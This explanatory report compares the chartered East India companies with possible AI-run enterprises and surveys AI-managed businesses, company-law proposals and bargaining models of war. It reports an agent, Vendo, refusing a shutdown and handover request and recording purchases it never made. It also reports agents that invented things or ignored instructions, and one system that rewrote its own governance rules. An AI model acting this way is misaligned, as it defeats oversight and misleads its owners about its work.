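# Could AI-run companies draw governments into conflict over computing power and markets?

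## What were chartered companies, and how did they draw their governments into conflict?

Chartered companies were trading companies that a ruler or legislature founded by charter, a formal grant of privileges that usually included a monopoly. The best known, the English and Dutch East India Companies, sometimes drew their home states into conflicts that benefited the company more than the country. Little has been written on whether companies run largely by artificial intelligence (AI) could do the same to secure chips, energy or markets against rivals.

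In this report, an AI-run enterprise is a company in which AI systems make most of the strategic and daily decisions, whoever owns it. No such firm yet operates at any great scale. Compute is the processing capacity that AI needs, including the chips, data centres and electricity behind it. Conflict means damaging hostile acts between states, from trade restrictions through sabotage to war, though for the chartered companies it nearly always meant war or the threat of it. Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal, and someone who carries it out an agent. The two may want different things, and the principal often cannot see what the agent is doing, a problem that shaped much of the history of the chartered companies.

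### Merchants with the powers of a state

Elizabeth I granted the English East India Company its charter in 1600. *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England* (Bogart, 2017) describes its terms. Shareholders who held enough stock elected a governor and a board of directors. The company received a monopoly over all English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan, a region that held much of the world's population. The monarch gained customs revenue, a lender in emergencies and some help with governing abroad. The merchants gained a market that was in principle free of English competitors, but the Crown could void their privileges at two years' notice.

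Monopolies were common among chartered companies, but a few companies also held sovereign powers. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, call these company-states. Their main cases are the Dutch East and West India Companies, the English East India Company and the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in what is now Canada. The charters of company-states let them found colonies, try civil and criminal cases, mint coins, collect taxes, keep ships and soldiers, and make war and peace with rulers outside Europe.

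The English company gained these powers gradually. According to *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a study of the company's archives, it could use the Crown's ships to wage war from 1600, raise its own forces and make peace with non-Christian rulers from 1661, govern Bombay from 1669 and mint money from 1677. By 1800 its military force was larger than England's. The NSW Bar Association's *Everything old is new again* recounts that an English court once declined to hear an Indian ruler's claim against the company because the company's power to make treaties was "in fact that of a state".

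Under its charter, the Hudson's Bay Company, like its predecessors, could fight indigenous peoples on its own authority but needed permission to make war on a European power. A company therefore had reason to want its own government's navy when it faced a rival European company backed by another state.

These companies were as new commercially as they were politically. Earlier merchants had pooled their money for one voyage at a time and could lose everything they owned if it failed. The company-states had joint stock, a permanent pool of capital that belonged to the company, and they limited what a shareholder could lose. The Dutch East India Company worked this way from 1602, and the English one from 1657. Permanent capital allowed a company to survive a lost fleet, wait out a fall in the price of pepper and plan decades ahead. Profit remained the overriding goal, but the companies used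 force as part of their business. One of the first Dutch governors-general in Asia told his superiors that "trade without war or war without trade cannot be maintained".

### Why rulers gave these powers away, and why they took them back

Phillips and Sharman begin their explanation of chartered companies with the weakness of European states. Around 1600, European rulers saw what Spain had gained from American silver and Portugal from Asian spices, and they wanted a share but could not pay for it. Many struggled to govern even their own territory and left tax collection to private contractors; England had no permanent public debt until 1694. Delegation was also familiar. Medieval towns and guilds had governed themselves under royal grants, and religious orders and groups of adventurers had fought wars of conquest. Charters for Asia extended this practice overseas, with investors carrying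 the risk.

For about a century and a half, company-states outcompeted the alternatives. They supplied their own protection, which unarmed merchants had to buy, and could use the same guns against competitors. The Portuguese Crown ran its Asian trade directly, through officials on three-year postings who had no stake in the revenue and diverted as much as they could. Its forces ran short of money, and the Dutch company took Malacca, Ceylon and the Spice Islands from it. Kings who tried to copy the company form without giving up control did no better. French investors distrusted their king's promises so much that nobles who owed fines could buy company shares instead.

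Company-states declined from the middle of the eighteenth century for two reasons. First, they conquered large territories, where armies and administrators came to cost more than the territories brought in. For most of that century, the Dutch East India Company spent more on ruling its possessions than it earned from trade, and by 1800 it was bankrupt. Second, the states at home grew stronger. They learned to tax and borrow on a larger scale, replaced patronage with salaried officials who had passed examinations, and cleared the seas of pirates, so ordinary merchants had little need of private navies. The British Crown took over the government of India in 1858, and the Hudson's Bay Company gave up its sovereign powers in 1870. When European governments revived chartered companies for the scramble for Africa and the Pacific, the new companies either folded within a few years or kept operating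 at a loss.

*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), a book by the same two scholars, also points to a change in ideas. As people came to think of public and private as separate spheres, a firm that taxed and made war lost its legitimacy as well as its usefulness. On this account, the companies held their powers for as long as the state could not do the job itself. If that is right, a government's dependence on a company matters more in a modern parallel than the company's size.

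### Ruler, directors, agents

The ruler delegated power to the company's directors, who delegated it to officials in Batavia, Madras or Hudson Bay. Those officials depended on distant trading posts and ships' captains. At each level, the person below knew more than the person above and had their own interests.

Distance made this worse. A one-way voyage between Europe and Asia took about five months, so officials in Calcutta waited most of a year for an answer to a question. The London managers of the Hudson's Bay Company told their people in North America that they were too far away to judge the company's affairs there, and "therefore wee must Leave it to your discretion". Companies tried to align their agents' interests with their own. The English East India Company let employees own shares and trade on their private account. The Hudson's Bay Company relied on bonuses, promotion and systematic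 bookkeeping, and also searched supply ships and intercepted private letters. Phillips and Sharman judge that company-states handled the problem better than their rivals did, though none of them got rid of corruption. An official with a private trade to protect might welcome a local war that the shareholders, or eventually the taxpayers, would pay for.

A government could also fail to control a company's directors. In January 1739 Britain and Spain signed a convention to settle their quarrel over Spanish seizures of British ships in the Caribbean, and Spain agreed to pay £95,000 in compensation. According to *War and Trade in the West Indies* (Pares, 1936), the South Sea Company, which held the contract to supply enslaved Africans to Spanish America, admitted that it had £68,000 belonging to the king of Spain, and the two governments planned to put this towards the compensation. The company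 balked. It had larger claims against the king, wanted its contract extended, and would not produce its accounts in proper form. The king threatened to suspend the contract, Spain never paid, and the two countries were at war by the end of the year.

Pares does not blame the company for the war. He sees deeper causes in the propaganda of the parliamentary Opposition, the ambitions of British merchants and the incompatible economic policies of the two countries. The company also had little to gain from war, since it stood to lose most if Spain suspended the contract. But the episode suggests that a company could help wreck a peace without wanting a war, by holding out for its own terms when the government needed it to give way.

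Some companies preferred peace. The Dutch West India Company captured half of Brazil from the Portuguese but later lost it, largely because its powerful directors and shareholders in Amsterdam had decided that peace would be more profitable, at least in Brazil. Whether a company favoured war depended on who received the gains and who bore the costs.

### Four routes from company to state

A company that wanted its government's help had four main ways to get it: lobbying, money, control of information, and acting first so that the state had to follow. These methods overlap, and a single company could use all four within a few decades. The evidence that they led to conflict is stronger for some than for others.

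Lobbying is the best documented way that chartered companies drew their governments into conflict. *House of Lords Journal Volume 11*, available on British History Online, records that on 22 April 1664 Thomas Clifford, a member of the House of Commons, presented the Lords with a list of injuries that English merchants had suffered from the Dutch. The East India Company claimed £148,000 for ships and goods and £87,000 for trading posts that the Dutch had burnt or spoiled. Claims from merchants trading to Turkey, Portugal and Africa brought the total to £714,500, which excluded the disputed spice island of Pularoone, valued in the list at more than £4 million. Both Houses then resolved to support the king against all opposition "with their Lives and Fortunes", and England and the Dutch Republic were at war within a year.

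Pressure also came from politicians with purposes of their own, who went looking for complaints and found that the companies had many. The notes to *The House of Commons Committee of Trade* (Seaward, 1987) show that the companies drew up their grievances after the Commons committee sent each of them an order. The notes also connect several of the committee's members to a court faction around the minister Henry Bennet.

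The East India Company helped to pay for the same war, after its own complaints had supplied part of the case for it. The company lent Charles II £120,000 in 1666 and 1667, when the fighting had strained his finances. Lending was one of several links between the company and the government. In 1695 the Commons began to investigate claims of bribery, including one that the company had spent more than £200,000 on influencing the king and members of Parliament. In the 1720s eight or nine of its current or former directors sat in the Commons.

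Bogart's evidence suggests that the company was paying chiefly to protect its monopoly, and he does not show it paying the government to go to war. Kings also took from the company as often as it offered. In 1641 Charles I made it hand over its stock of pepper, worth £63,283, in return for a promise of instalments, only some of which were paid. The loans are therefore evidence that the treasury and its lender depended on each other. They may plausibly have influenced decisions about war and peace too, but that is an inference.

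The argument that companies controlled information rests on events at Amboyna, an island in what is now Indonesia. In 1623 Dutch officials there accused a group of English company merchants and Japanese soldiers of plotting to seize a Dutch fort, tortured them and put them to death. Twenty-one men died. Historians still disagree about whether a plot existed. Clulow (2020), in *Pamphlets, Propaganda, and the Amboina Conspiracy Trial in the Classroom*, explains that more than five thousand pages of records offer little clarity because so many of the witnesses were on the payroll of one company or the other. This bears on the principal-agent problem, because the government in London had to rely heavily on parties with a stake in the answer to learn what had happened.

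The English company made full use of this position. It commissioned a large painting of the tortures and, more importantly, a pamphlet, *A true relation of the uniust, cruell, and barbarous proceedings*, in which Skinner collected the survivors' most explosive testimony and exaggerated it for effect. The Dutch side had a pamphlet too, but under English pressure the States-General, the Dutch parliament, declared it a libel, as the teaching site Amboyna.org explains in *Warring Pamphlets*. No war came in the 1620s. Yet the English pamphlet appeared again in 1651, 1665 and 1672, each time in the year an Anglo-Dutch war began or the year before. Clulow holds that these books underpinned a sharp deterioration in Anglo-Dutch relations. The dates alone show only that the story was available whenever someone wanted to stir up feeling against the Dutch, up to half a century after the company first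 paid for it.

Of the ways companies drew their governments into conflict, acting first depended most on distance. Diplomats call the result a fait accompli, a change made before others can object, which they must then accept or struggle to reverse. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal attacked the East India Company's fort at Calcutta. Robert Clive recaptured the city for the company in January 1757 and won Bengal at the Battle of Plassey that June. In 1765 the company took over the right to tax some 10 million Bengalis, about twice the population of England. Letters took five months each way, so ministers could hardly have steered these events and could only decide how to respond afterwards. When the company ran into a financial crisis, Parliament bailed it out and tightened its oversight. Over the following decades, the British state became responsible for the empire that the company's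 officers had won.

*Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* draws on the records of 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders, which point to ambition in London as well as among headstrong men in the field. As early as 1689 the directors told their council in Bombay that larger revenues must "make us a nation in India". Clive went further than his employers could have foreseen when they gave him his instructions, but in a direction they had favoured for two generations.

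### Where the analogy stops

Technology firms are now often compared to the East India Company. Business Today's *Bigger than nations* (2026) reports one such comparison, made in February 2026 by Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, who considers big technology firms bigger than most sovereign nations. But a company-state such as the East India Company was distinguished less by its size than by its soldiers, warships and courts, and a sovereign's written permission to use them. No AI company has an army or that kind of permission.

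*Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of six essays on the politics of technology billionaires, makes the same distinction. Colonial companies maintained their own armies, while today's technology owners work through the state by funding campaigns, seeking subsidies and encouraging governments to pursue territory or resources that would suit the owners. Two other essayists in the collection emphasize that governments also conscript technology firms into national security projects. *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) likewise expects public and private power to become entangled, through both cooperation and contest, and does not foresee technology companies replacing states.

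The comparison is therefore useful for what it shows about companies' influence over governments. An AI-run enterprise could not win a province as Clive did, though it might take some smaller step that its government then felt bound to defend. Critics at the time were already worried about this influence. Thomas Hobbes compared corporations to lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man", and Edmund Burke and Adam Smith both thought that corporate power drew on the power of the state.

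The modern case differs in two further ways, which do not uniformly make it milder. First, messages now arrive at once, so owners and ministers can no longer attribute their ignorance of a company's actions to a five-month sea voyage. An AI system may still act faster than they can follow, or for reasons they cannot reconstruct, which would again leave them unaware of what the company is doing or why. This is conjecture, and depends on how closely people watch such systems. Second, many governments now run essential services on computer systems that private firms own. A firm able to switch off such a system does not need to persuade any official, which gives it a form of power the chartered companies never had. Atal and colleagues give the example of Elon Musk, who in 2022 disabled Ukrainian access to the Starlink satellite network during the war with Russia, in their account to thwart a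 planned counteroffensive.

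## How far can AI run a company today, and what does the law allow?

AI systems already run a handful of small shops and online businesses, backed by human-owned companies. How much the humans still decide varies widely. This matters for conflict because a government that wants to hold someone answerable for a company's conduct must first find out who chose that conduct. The table sets out four degrees of autonomy.

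| Degree of autonomy | Who makes the decisions | What humans still do | Real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | People | Decide everything, with AI drafting, calculating or advising | Ordinary firms that use AI |
| AI as manager, with human approval | AI, from day to day | Set the direction and approve major decisions | Steve-001; the Dutch zero-person company |
| AI in control, with a passive human owner | AI, including on strategy | Put up the money, take the profit and carry the legal responsibility | Andon Labs' shop and café come closest |
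| No human owner | AI | Nothing, or a signature where the law insists on one | None of the businesses described here |

If humans can approve or reject an AI's decisions, whether the company counts as an AI-run enterprise depends on how they use that power. An owner who approves hundreds of proposals a week without reading them has, in practice, handed control of the company to the AI.

### Snacks, coffee and software

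In mid-2025 the start-up Andon Labs installed a vending machine at the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, and put an AI agent in charge of it. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the agent was meant to run the business with no human input. Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson told him that after six months the machine was doing so well that it had become slightly boring, and that he now doubted people could do much better. Petersson is judging his own company's work, and Lichtenberg gives no sales or profit figures.

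Andon later gave agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Sweden to run. A lead agent acts as chief executive and delegates purchasing, customer messages and logistics to other agents. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made the offers. At the San Francisco shop, an agent named Luna hired two full-time workers. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection.

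By Petersson's count, no humans make decisions in these businesses. But Andon Labs, rather than Luna, legally employs the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay. Andon also chose the experiment and built the agents, so it can stop being a passive owner whenever it wants.

The agents do best with one thing at a time. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 journalists at Fortune magazine tried to break Vendo, an Andon agent whose job was to buy supplies for attendees. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper. It also refused when one journalist told it to shut itself down and hand over to a human, but this is hard to interpret because the journalist was a customer, not its owner. Vendo could not handle the number of requests. It lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had never made, and then ordered everything the night before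 the conference, so the goods barely arrived in time.

The accounting firm KPMG and the University of Amsterdam ran into a related problem with what they call a zero-person company, which began with five agents in executive roles. The chief executive, Avery Jameson, decided to open a webshop for personalised AI art after consulting a human supervisory board that monitors and coaches the agents. Sander Klous, who leads the project with the entrepreneur Nart Wielaard, found that an agent given a whole human job, such as finance chief, tended to drift and make things up. Some agents ignored their instructions or stopped working.

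The researchers then mapped the company's processes in detail and gave each small task to a separate agent, creating what Klous calls an "army of disposable agents". He reports that this works much better, although KPMG gives no financial results. It also made the system somewhat less autonomous, because people had to work out how the company should operate before the agents could run it reliably.

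Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought three small digital businesses and runs them with Steve-001, a network of agents. Skyfall's figures, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, show that monthly revenue has risen by 127.7% at one business and is still 3% below its level at purchase at another. The third is too new to judge. A human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

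Skyfall supplied these results itself at the launch in November 2026. Three businesses are too few to separate good management from luck, or from the attention that any new owner brings. Higher revenue also doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, and a small firm can double its sales by winning a few customers.

A mishap during a routine website update may be more informative. A growth agent assigned the job to an engineering agent, and the two kept passing it back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the access to do the work. Steve eventually changed its own rules and added a coordinating agent to settle such disputes. Most owners would welcome that fix, but it also meant that an AI system had changed how the company governs itself. In a larger firm, the owners would want to know about such changes before they took effect.

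### From three web businesses to a multinational

These experiments show that AI agents can do many of the ordinary jobs of management, including hiring, purchasing and dividing up work, for months at a time and with real money. They are weaker evidence about large firms, which have to handle thousands of demands at once. Vendo failed to handle simultaneous demands from 25 people. Petersson says that the simpler the operation, the better the AI performs. He estimates that full replacement is zero years away for vending machines, two for a company like Walmart and five for health care. Those dates are a founder's guesses, but the order is plausible, since he ranks the businesses by how much regulation and physical unpredictability they face.

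Skyfall's earlier research supports the same conclusion. In late 2025, Skyfall published Mini Amusement Parks, a business simulator in which human players ran a theme park several times better than the leading AI agents. That result is a year old, and newer models may well do better.

A large company might in one respect be easier to hand over to AI than a café. It has already divided its work into recorded, repeatable tasks, which the Amsterdam researchers had to do by hand, and it employs people for the physical jobs. AI could then gain control of a major firm gradually, as executives approved more and more of what their systems proposed, without a small AI-run business having to grow into a large one. This is an inference, and none of the cases tests it.

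They also do not test how an AI manager would behave if it had a reason to involve a government. A café in Sweden does not compete for scarce chips or electricity, and it has nothing a government would want. The labour inspection is the closest any of these businesses is reported to have come to dealing with a state.

### What the law asks of humans

A company is a legal person, which means it can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Software is not a legal person, so an AI system that manages a business needs a company to act through. Company law has generally assumed that humans control companies.

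Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. A board could follow an AI system's advice every time and still satisfy this rule, although directors who never used their own judgement might breach their duties to shareholders. Argentina's present law is stricter about a company's members. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that the law does not recognise a company without people behind it, whether they take part directly or represent another company that does.

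Legal scholars have debated whether existing company law already allows software to control a company with no human members. Shawn Bayern argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, a flexible American form, with an operating agreement that requires it to follow a computer program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member. Lynn LoPucki accepted that such companies were possible but thought them dangerous, because they would have their greatest advantage in crime and terrorism. It is uncertain whether courts would uphold the arrangement, since many statutes dissolve a company that stays without members for too long.

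Some American states, including Utah and Idaho, have moved to bar legal personhood for AI. But a company is already a legal person, and such laws don't obviously prevent it from doing whatever a program recommends.

### The A-corp

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that it can be hard to establish which AI caused a harm, as the law requires, because agents can copy themselves, merge with others or disappear. They imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody will accept responsibility for the agent that approved the change.

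Their remedy is a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which humans would own and AIs would run.

1. One or more identifiable people own the company. Like any other, it can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued.
2. The owners give an AI manager a secure digital certificate that identifies the company and no other.
3. The manager presents the certificate whenever it acts for the company, for example to sign a contract, apply for a loan or sell an asset. Without the certificate, the company has legally done nothing.
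4. The manager can grant narrower permissions to other AIs, such as authority to buy supplies up to a certain value.
5. If the company causes harm, the certificate leads investigators to the company and from there to its owners. The company can lose its assets in damages, and the owners may be responsible too if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

The design is meant to solve two problems of identity. The first, which Arbel and his co-authors call thin identity, is how to connect each act by an AI to a human being. The second, which they call thick identity, is how to identify AI agents as lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved and gives it a reason to stop. They expect thick identity to develop without a regulator's help, because an AI manager that relies on its company's money and compute will avoid sharing control with AIs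 that have different goals.

They want both kinds because they doubt that making owners liable will be enough. AI agents make a great many decisions that no human reviews, and people delegate to them to avoid that work. The London managers of the Hudson's Bay Company accepted a similar trade-off when they left matters in North America to their agents' discretion.

The certificate should work well for acts that need legal recognition, such as a contract or a loan. It would do less about an AI that broke into a rival's network or spread a false story about a foreign competitor, because neither act needs a certificate to take effect. Investigators would have to trace the culprit by other means. Passive owners could also argue that they had no reasonable chance to prevent a harm they knew nothing about, and a court would have to decide whether leaving an AI unwatched was itself a fault.

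The A-corp is so far only a proposal. Arbel and colleagues do not expect enough firms to adopt it by choice, and they consider whether it should be compulsory.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

In late May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace Argentina's general companies law, in force since 1972. Most of the bill deals with ordinary matters such as registration, but it would also create two legal categories for companies that run on software.

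The first is the automated company. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) quotes the definition as any company that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human staff for its ordinary operation. Such a company must declare that it is automated in its articles and include the word "Automatizada" in its name. It would still have owners and directors, and a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

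The other category is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, whose rules are written in computer code and run on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger. It is the more autonomous of the two, but the bill still requires several humans. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) lists a human representative for acts that need a person's signature, a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules apply. The Next Web also reads the bill as making human shareholders optional. However, the chapter on DAOs provides for members whom the organisation must identify, and it requires human administrators.

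Milei went further on 4 June, when he and his deregulation minister, Federico Sturzenegger, announced the "non-human corporation" in an article for the Financial Times. In extracts published in Buenos Aires Times' *Milei promises tech firms new laws and ‘unregulated’ AI in Argentina* (2026), they claim that the creation of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 introduced limited liability and "unleashed capitalism's full potential". They argue that companies run by AI agents need the same legal framework, and that Buenos Aires could become for AI what Amsterdam was for the age of sail. They also promised to leave AI itself unregulated.

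They argued that, legally, such companies could not exist without limited liability. As PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports, they cited a 2023 case in which a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, which would make its members personally liable for its debts. They also said that companies would have to disclose their ultimate owners. If the final law includes that duty, it will allow fully automated management more readily than it allows companies without owners.

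The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied in the same newspaper four days later. He recalled that the Dutch company burnt down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, made the colonial city of Batavia its capital there, and went on to rule the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires might become a "new Batavia". According to Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Milei, the Tech Bros and AI Dreams*, he foresaw companies that would hire, invest, litigate and donate without humans. Donations would bring such a company into politics without the use of soldiers. The Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026) objected that Milei's history left out the company's wars and its slaughter of the people of the Banda Islands, who had resisted its demand for exclusive trade.

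Milei answered Harari on 18 June in an official communiqué, Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026). He argued that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, people who deal with them have an even greater need for a legal entity whose assets they can claim. Arbel and his co-authors make a similar case for the A-corp, but they would require identifiable human owners.

Milei also thought that Harari had contradicted himself by saying both that AI cannot be punished and that it would do anything to avoid bankruptcy, which for an AI would resemble death. Milei suggested that such an AI would probably keep strictly within the law. This is a fair point against Harari, but it does not show that the AI would obey the law. A manager determined to avoid bankruptcy may obey the law until business turns bad, then take desperate risks. Milei also assumes that the AI wants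 its company to survive, which depends on how people have built and instructed it.

Milei replied that the state had delegated to the East India Company its powers to govern territory, use force and make treaties, so the state "caused and allowed the abuse". An ordinary company would be in a different position, because a court can dissolve it or strip it of its assets. He is right about where the powers came from, and an Argentine automated company would have no fleet. But chartered companies sometimes affected war and peace without using those powers, in ways that an automated company could too. The South Sea Company helped to wreck a settlement with Spain by withholding money and accounts, and the English East India Company supplied Parliament with a list of grievances.

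Some of the opposition in Argentina was about human owners hiding behind a company and had little to do with AI escaping control. At a Senate committee hearing on 11 August, described in Senado de la Nación's *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General*, the company lawyer Ricardo Nissen said that the bill served only to limit businesspeople's liability, so that they answered for nothing. Supporters at the hearing included the head of the government's financial intelligence unit, who said that the bill would keep and strengthen money-laundering controls. Sebastián Heredia Querro, a lawyer and technology entrepreneur, warned that founders would keep leaving for places such as Delaware if Argentina did not modernise its law.

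The criticism had some effect. Later in August, Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's bloc in the Senate, announced that the government would tighten the rules on responsibility for automated companies. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) took this to end the idea of a company with no human participation. The bill was still in committee on 2 October. A separate proposal in the lower house also combines automated companies with human responsibility.

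Bullrich spoke of physical persons being responsible, but she also said the administrative body would need at least one legal person able to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company. Unless the final text makes a human ultimately responsible, one company could answer for another, and it would be harder to find the person who should be overseeing the AI.

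## When does a firm gain from a conflict that its country loses by?

A firm can gain from a conflict that its country loses by if it collects a large share of the spoils and bears a small share of the losses. Explaining why such a conflict would happen is harder, because a rival state could usually make concessions to avoid it, and the firm's own government could usually find a way to make the firm rich that did the country less harm. In the models described here, conflict means war, but the evidence about real companies comes from covert coups and other secret interventions.

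### The puzzle of war

War destroys wealth that the two sides could have divided between them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two people who have $100 to share. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each of them on average, so any split that gives each of them more than $30 is better for both than a fight.

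Suppose one state would win a war against another with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c₁ and c₂, as fractions of the prize. Both then prefer to war any settlement that gives the first state a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂. A stronger state can demand a larger share, but its strength doesn't explain why the two sides fight instead of settling.

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fail to agree. The first is private information combined with a motive to bluff. If both people in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each has a reason to exaggerate. The second reason is that a state may be unable to commit to a deal, for instance because it will be strong enough to break the deal later. Fearon is less persuaded by a third explanation, that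 some prizes can't be divided, since states can add cash or concessions on other matters. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this view of war as failed bargaining has displaced the older one in widely used textbooks. But the bargaining view treats each state as one person, who receives the gains from war and suffers the losses. Fearon acknowledges this in a footnote. He sets aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of war while the population suffers the harm, although he thinks such cases are very important in practice.

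Lake and Wan note that recent research has turned to decision-makers whose incentives differ from those of their state. These are the cases that matter for companies. In their dealings with Spain in 1739, for example, the British government and the South Sea Company had different things to gain and lose.

### Jackson and Morelli's model

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, separate the country from whoever decides whether it fights. That could be a monarch, a president, a ruling clique or the median voter; "leader" covers them all. Their model has five terms:

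- w is a country's wealth.
- p is its chance of winning, which may depend on the wealth of both sides.
- C is the fraction of its own wealth that each country loses by fighting, whether it wins or not.
- G is the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes.
- B is political bias, the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk.

A leader who owns 5% of the country's wealth and would receive 5% of the spoils has a bias of 1, which means they are unbiased. If the same leader would receive 15% of the spoils, their bias is 3. The gains can also be power, prestige or favours to friendly companies. Bias can fall below 1, for example if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat.

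Without any payments between the countries, a leader wants war if:

B × p × G × w(rival) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × w(own)

The left side is the country's expected spoils multiplied by the leader's bias. The right side is the country's expected losses, which are the cost of fighting plus the wealth it would lose in defeat. The leader's personal fortune cancels out, leaving only the ratio between the two shares.

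If both leaders are unbiased, at most one of them will want war. When each side's chance of winning is proportional to its wealth, neither will, because each country's expected spoils equal its expected losses before counting the cost of fighting. If the odds are even regardless of wealth, an unbiased leader of a poor country may want to attack a rich one because the poor country has more to win than to lose.

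Even then, the rich country can prevent war by paying the other country. War shrinks the two countries' combined wealth, so the target always stands to lose more than the attacker would gain. This leads to Jackson and Morelli's main result, that two unbiased countries never fight if they can make binding transfers to each other. They offer it as one explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders are on average less biased than dictators. Two democracies could still fight if their leaders were biased enough.

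If the deal isn't binding, the recipient can take the payment and attack anyway, with more wealth and perhaps better odds. In one of their examples, a payment of 10 fails to prevent war because it raises the attacker's chance of winning from a half to three quarters. A payment of 8 hardly changes the odds, and it keeps the peace. By the same logic, trying to appease a rival with advanced chips might strengthen it more than paying it in something with no military use.

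### An example with two countries

Suppose two countries, North and South, each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. Jackson and Morelli set C, the share of its wealth each country spends on fighting, at 0.1, and G, the share of the loser's wealth that the winner takes, at 0.4. Each country can expect to gain 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20 and to lose 30, made up of 10 for the fighting and 20 for the even chance of forfeiting 40. War therefore costs each country 10 on average. A leader with bias B attacks only if B × 20 is greater than 30, so B must be above 1.5.

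If North's leader has a bias of 3 and South's leader has a bias of 1, North's leader values the war at 3 × 20 − 30 = 30. Jackson and Morelli assume that leaders take the same share of a concession as of the spoils, so North's leader values each unit that South pays at 3. A payment of 10 is therefore worth 30 to North's leader, the same as the war. South would lose 10 by fighting, so it is just willing to pay this amount, and there is peace.

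If both leaders have a bias of 3, each would want a payment to stay at peace and neither would make one, so they fight even though both countries lose. The table adds two cases, with biases of 2 and 4, calculated the same way.

| Bias of North's leader | Bias of South's leader | Outcome | Change in North's wealth | Change in South's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Peace without payment | 0 | 0 |
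| 2 | 1 | South pays 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 3 | 1 | South pays 10 | +10 | −10 |
| 4 | 1 | War, because North's leader wants 12.5 and South will pay at most 10 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 3 | War | −10 | −10 |

North's citizens do better under a leader with a bias of 3 than under one who shares their interests, as long as South's leader is unbiased. A country may therefore tolerate or even choose a hawkish agent, because rivals will pay to avoid war with that agent. Jackson and Morelli find that when countries can pick their leaders' biases and make binding transfers, every peaceful equilibrium has at least one leader more warlike than the citizens.

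Choosing a biased leader is risky, because conditions may change afterward. Suppose the winner turns out to be able to take 60% of the loser's wealth instead of 40%. North's leader, with a bias of 3, now wants almost 17 to stay at peace. South still loses only 10 on average by fighting, so it refuses, and the two countries go to war. Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties can indirectly cause wars, because the prospect of collecting payments encourages countries to choose biased leaders.

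A company could serve a government in the same way. Ministers might tolerate a firm that loudly demands action against a foreign competitor if those demands win concessions the ministers couldn't have won alone. They would be taking the same risk as North's citizens.

### Adding a firm

Jackson and Morelli's model doesn't include companies, so this illustration adds a hypothetical firm with hypothetical figures. The two countries are the same as before, except that both leaders are now unbiased. The firm is based in North and would take 30% of the country's spoils and bear 2% of its losses.

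The firm's expected share of the spoils is 30% of 20, or 6. Its expected share of the losses is 2% of 30, or 0.6. It therefore gains 6 − 0.6 = 5.4 from a war in which North as a whole loses 10. Everyone else in North loses a combined 15.4.

The firm has a bias of 15 by Jackson and Morelli's measure, but it cannot order a war. It has to offer the government enough money, or anything else that ministers value, to start one. If the government demands a payment of λ (lambda) for each unit of national loss, it will want 10λ for a war that loses the country 10. The firm can afford at most 5.4, so it succeeds if λ is below 0.54. A government with a λ of 1 would demand a payment equal to the whole national loss, which is more than the firm could afford.

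A firm's bias determines whether it wants the war, and the size of its gain determines how much it can spend to bring it about. A smaller firm with 3% of the spoils and 0.2% of the losses would also have a bias of 15. But it would gain only 0.54, so it could get the war only from a government willing to trade away the national interest for money at a λ below 0.054.

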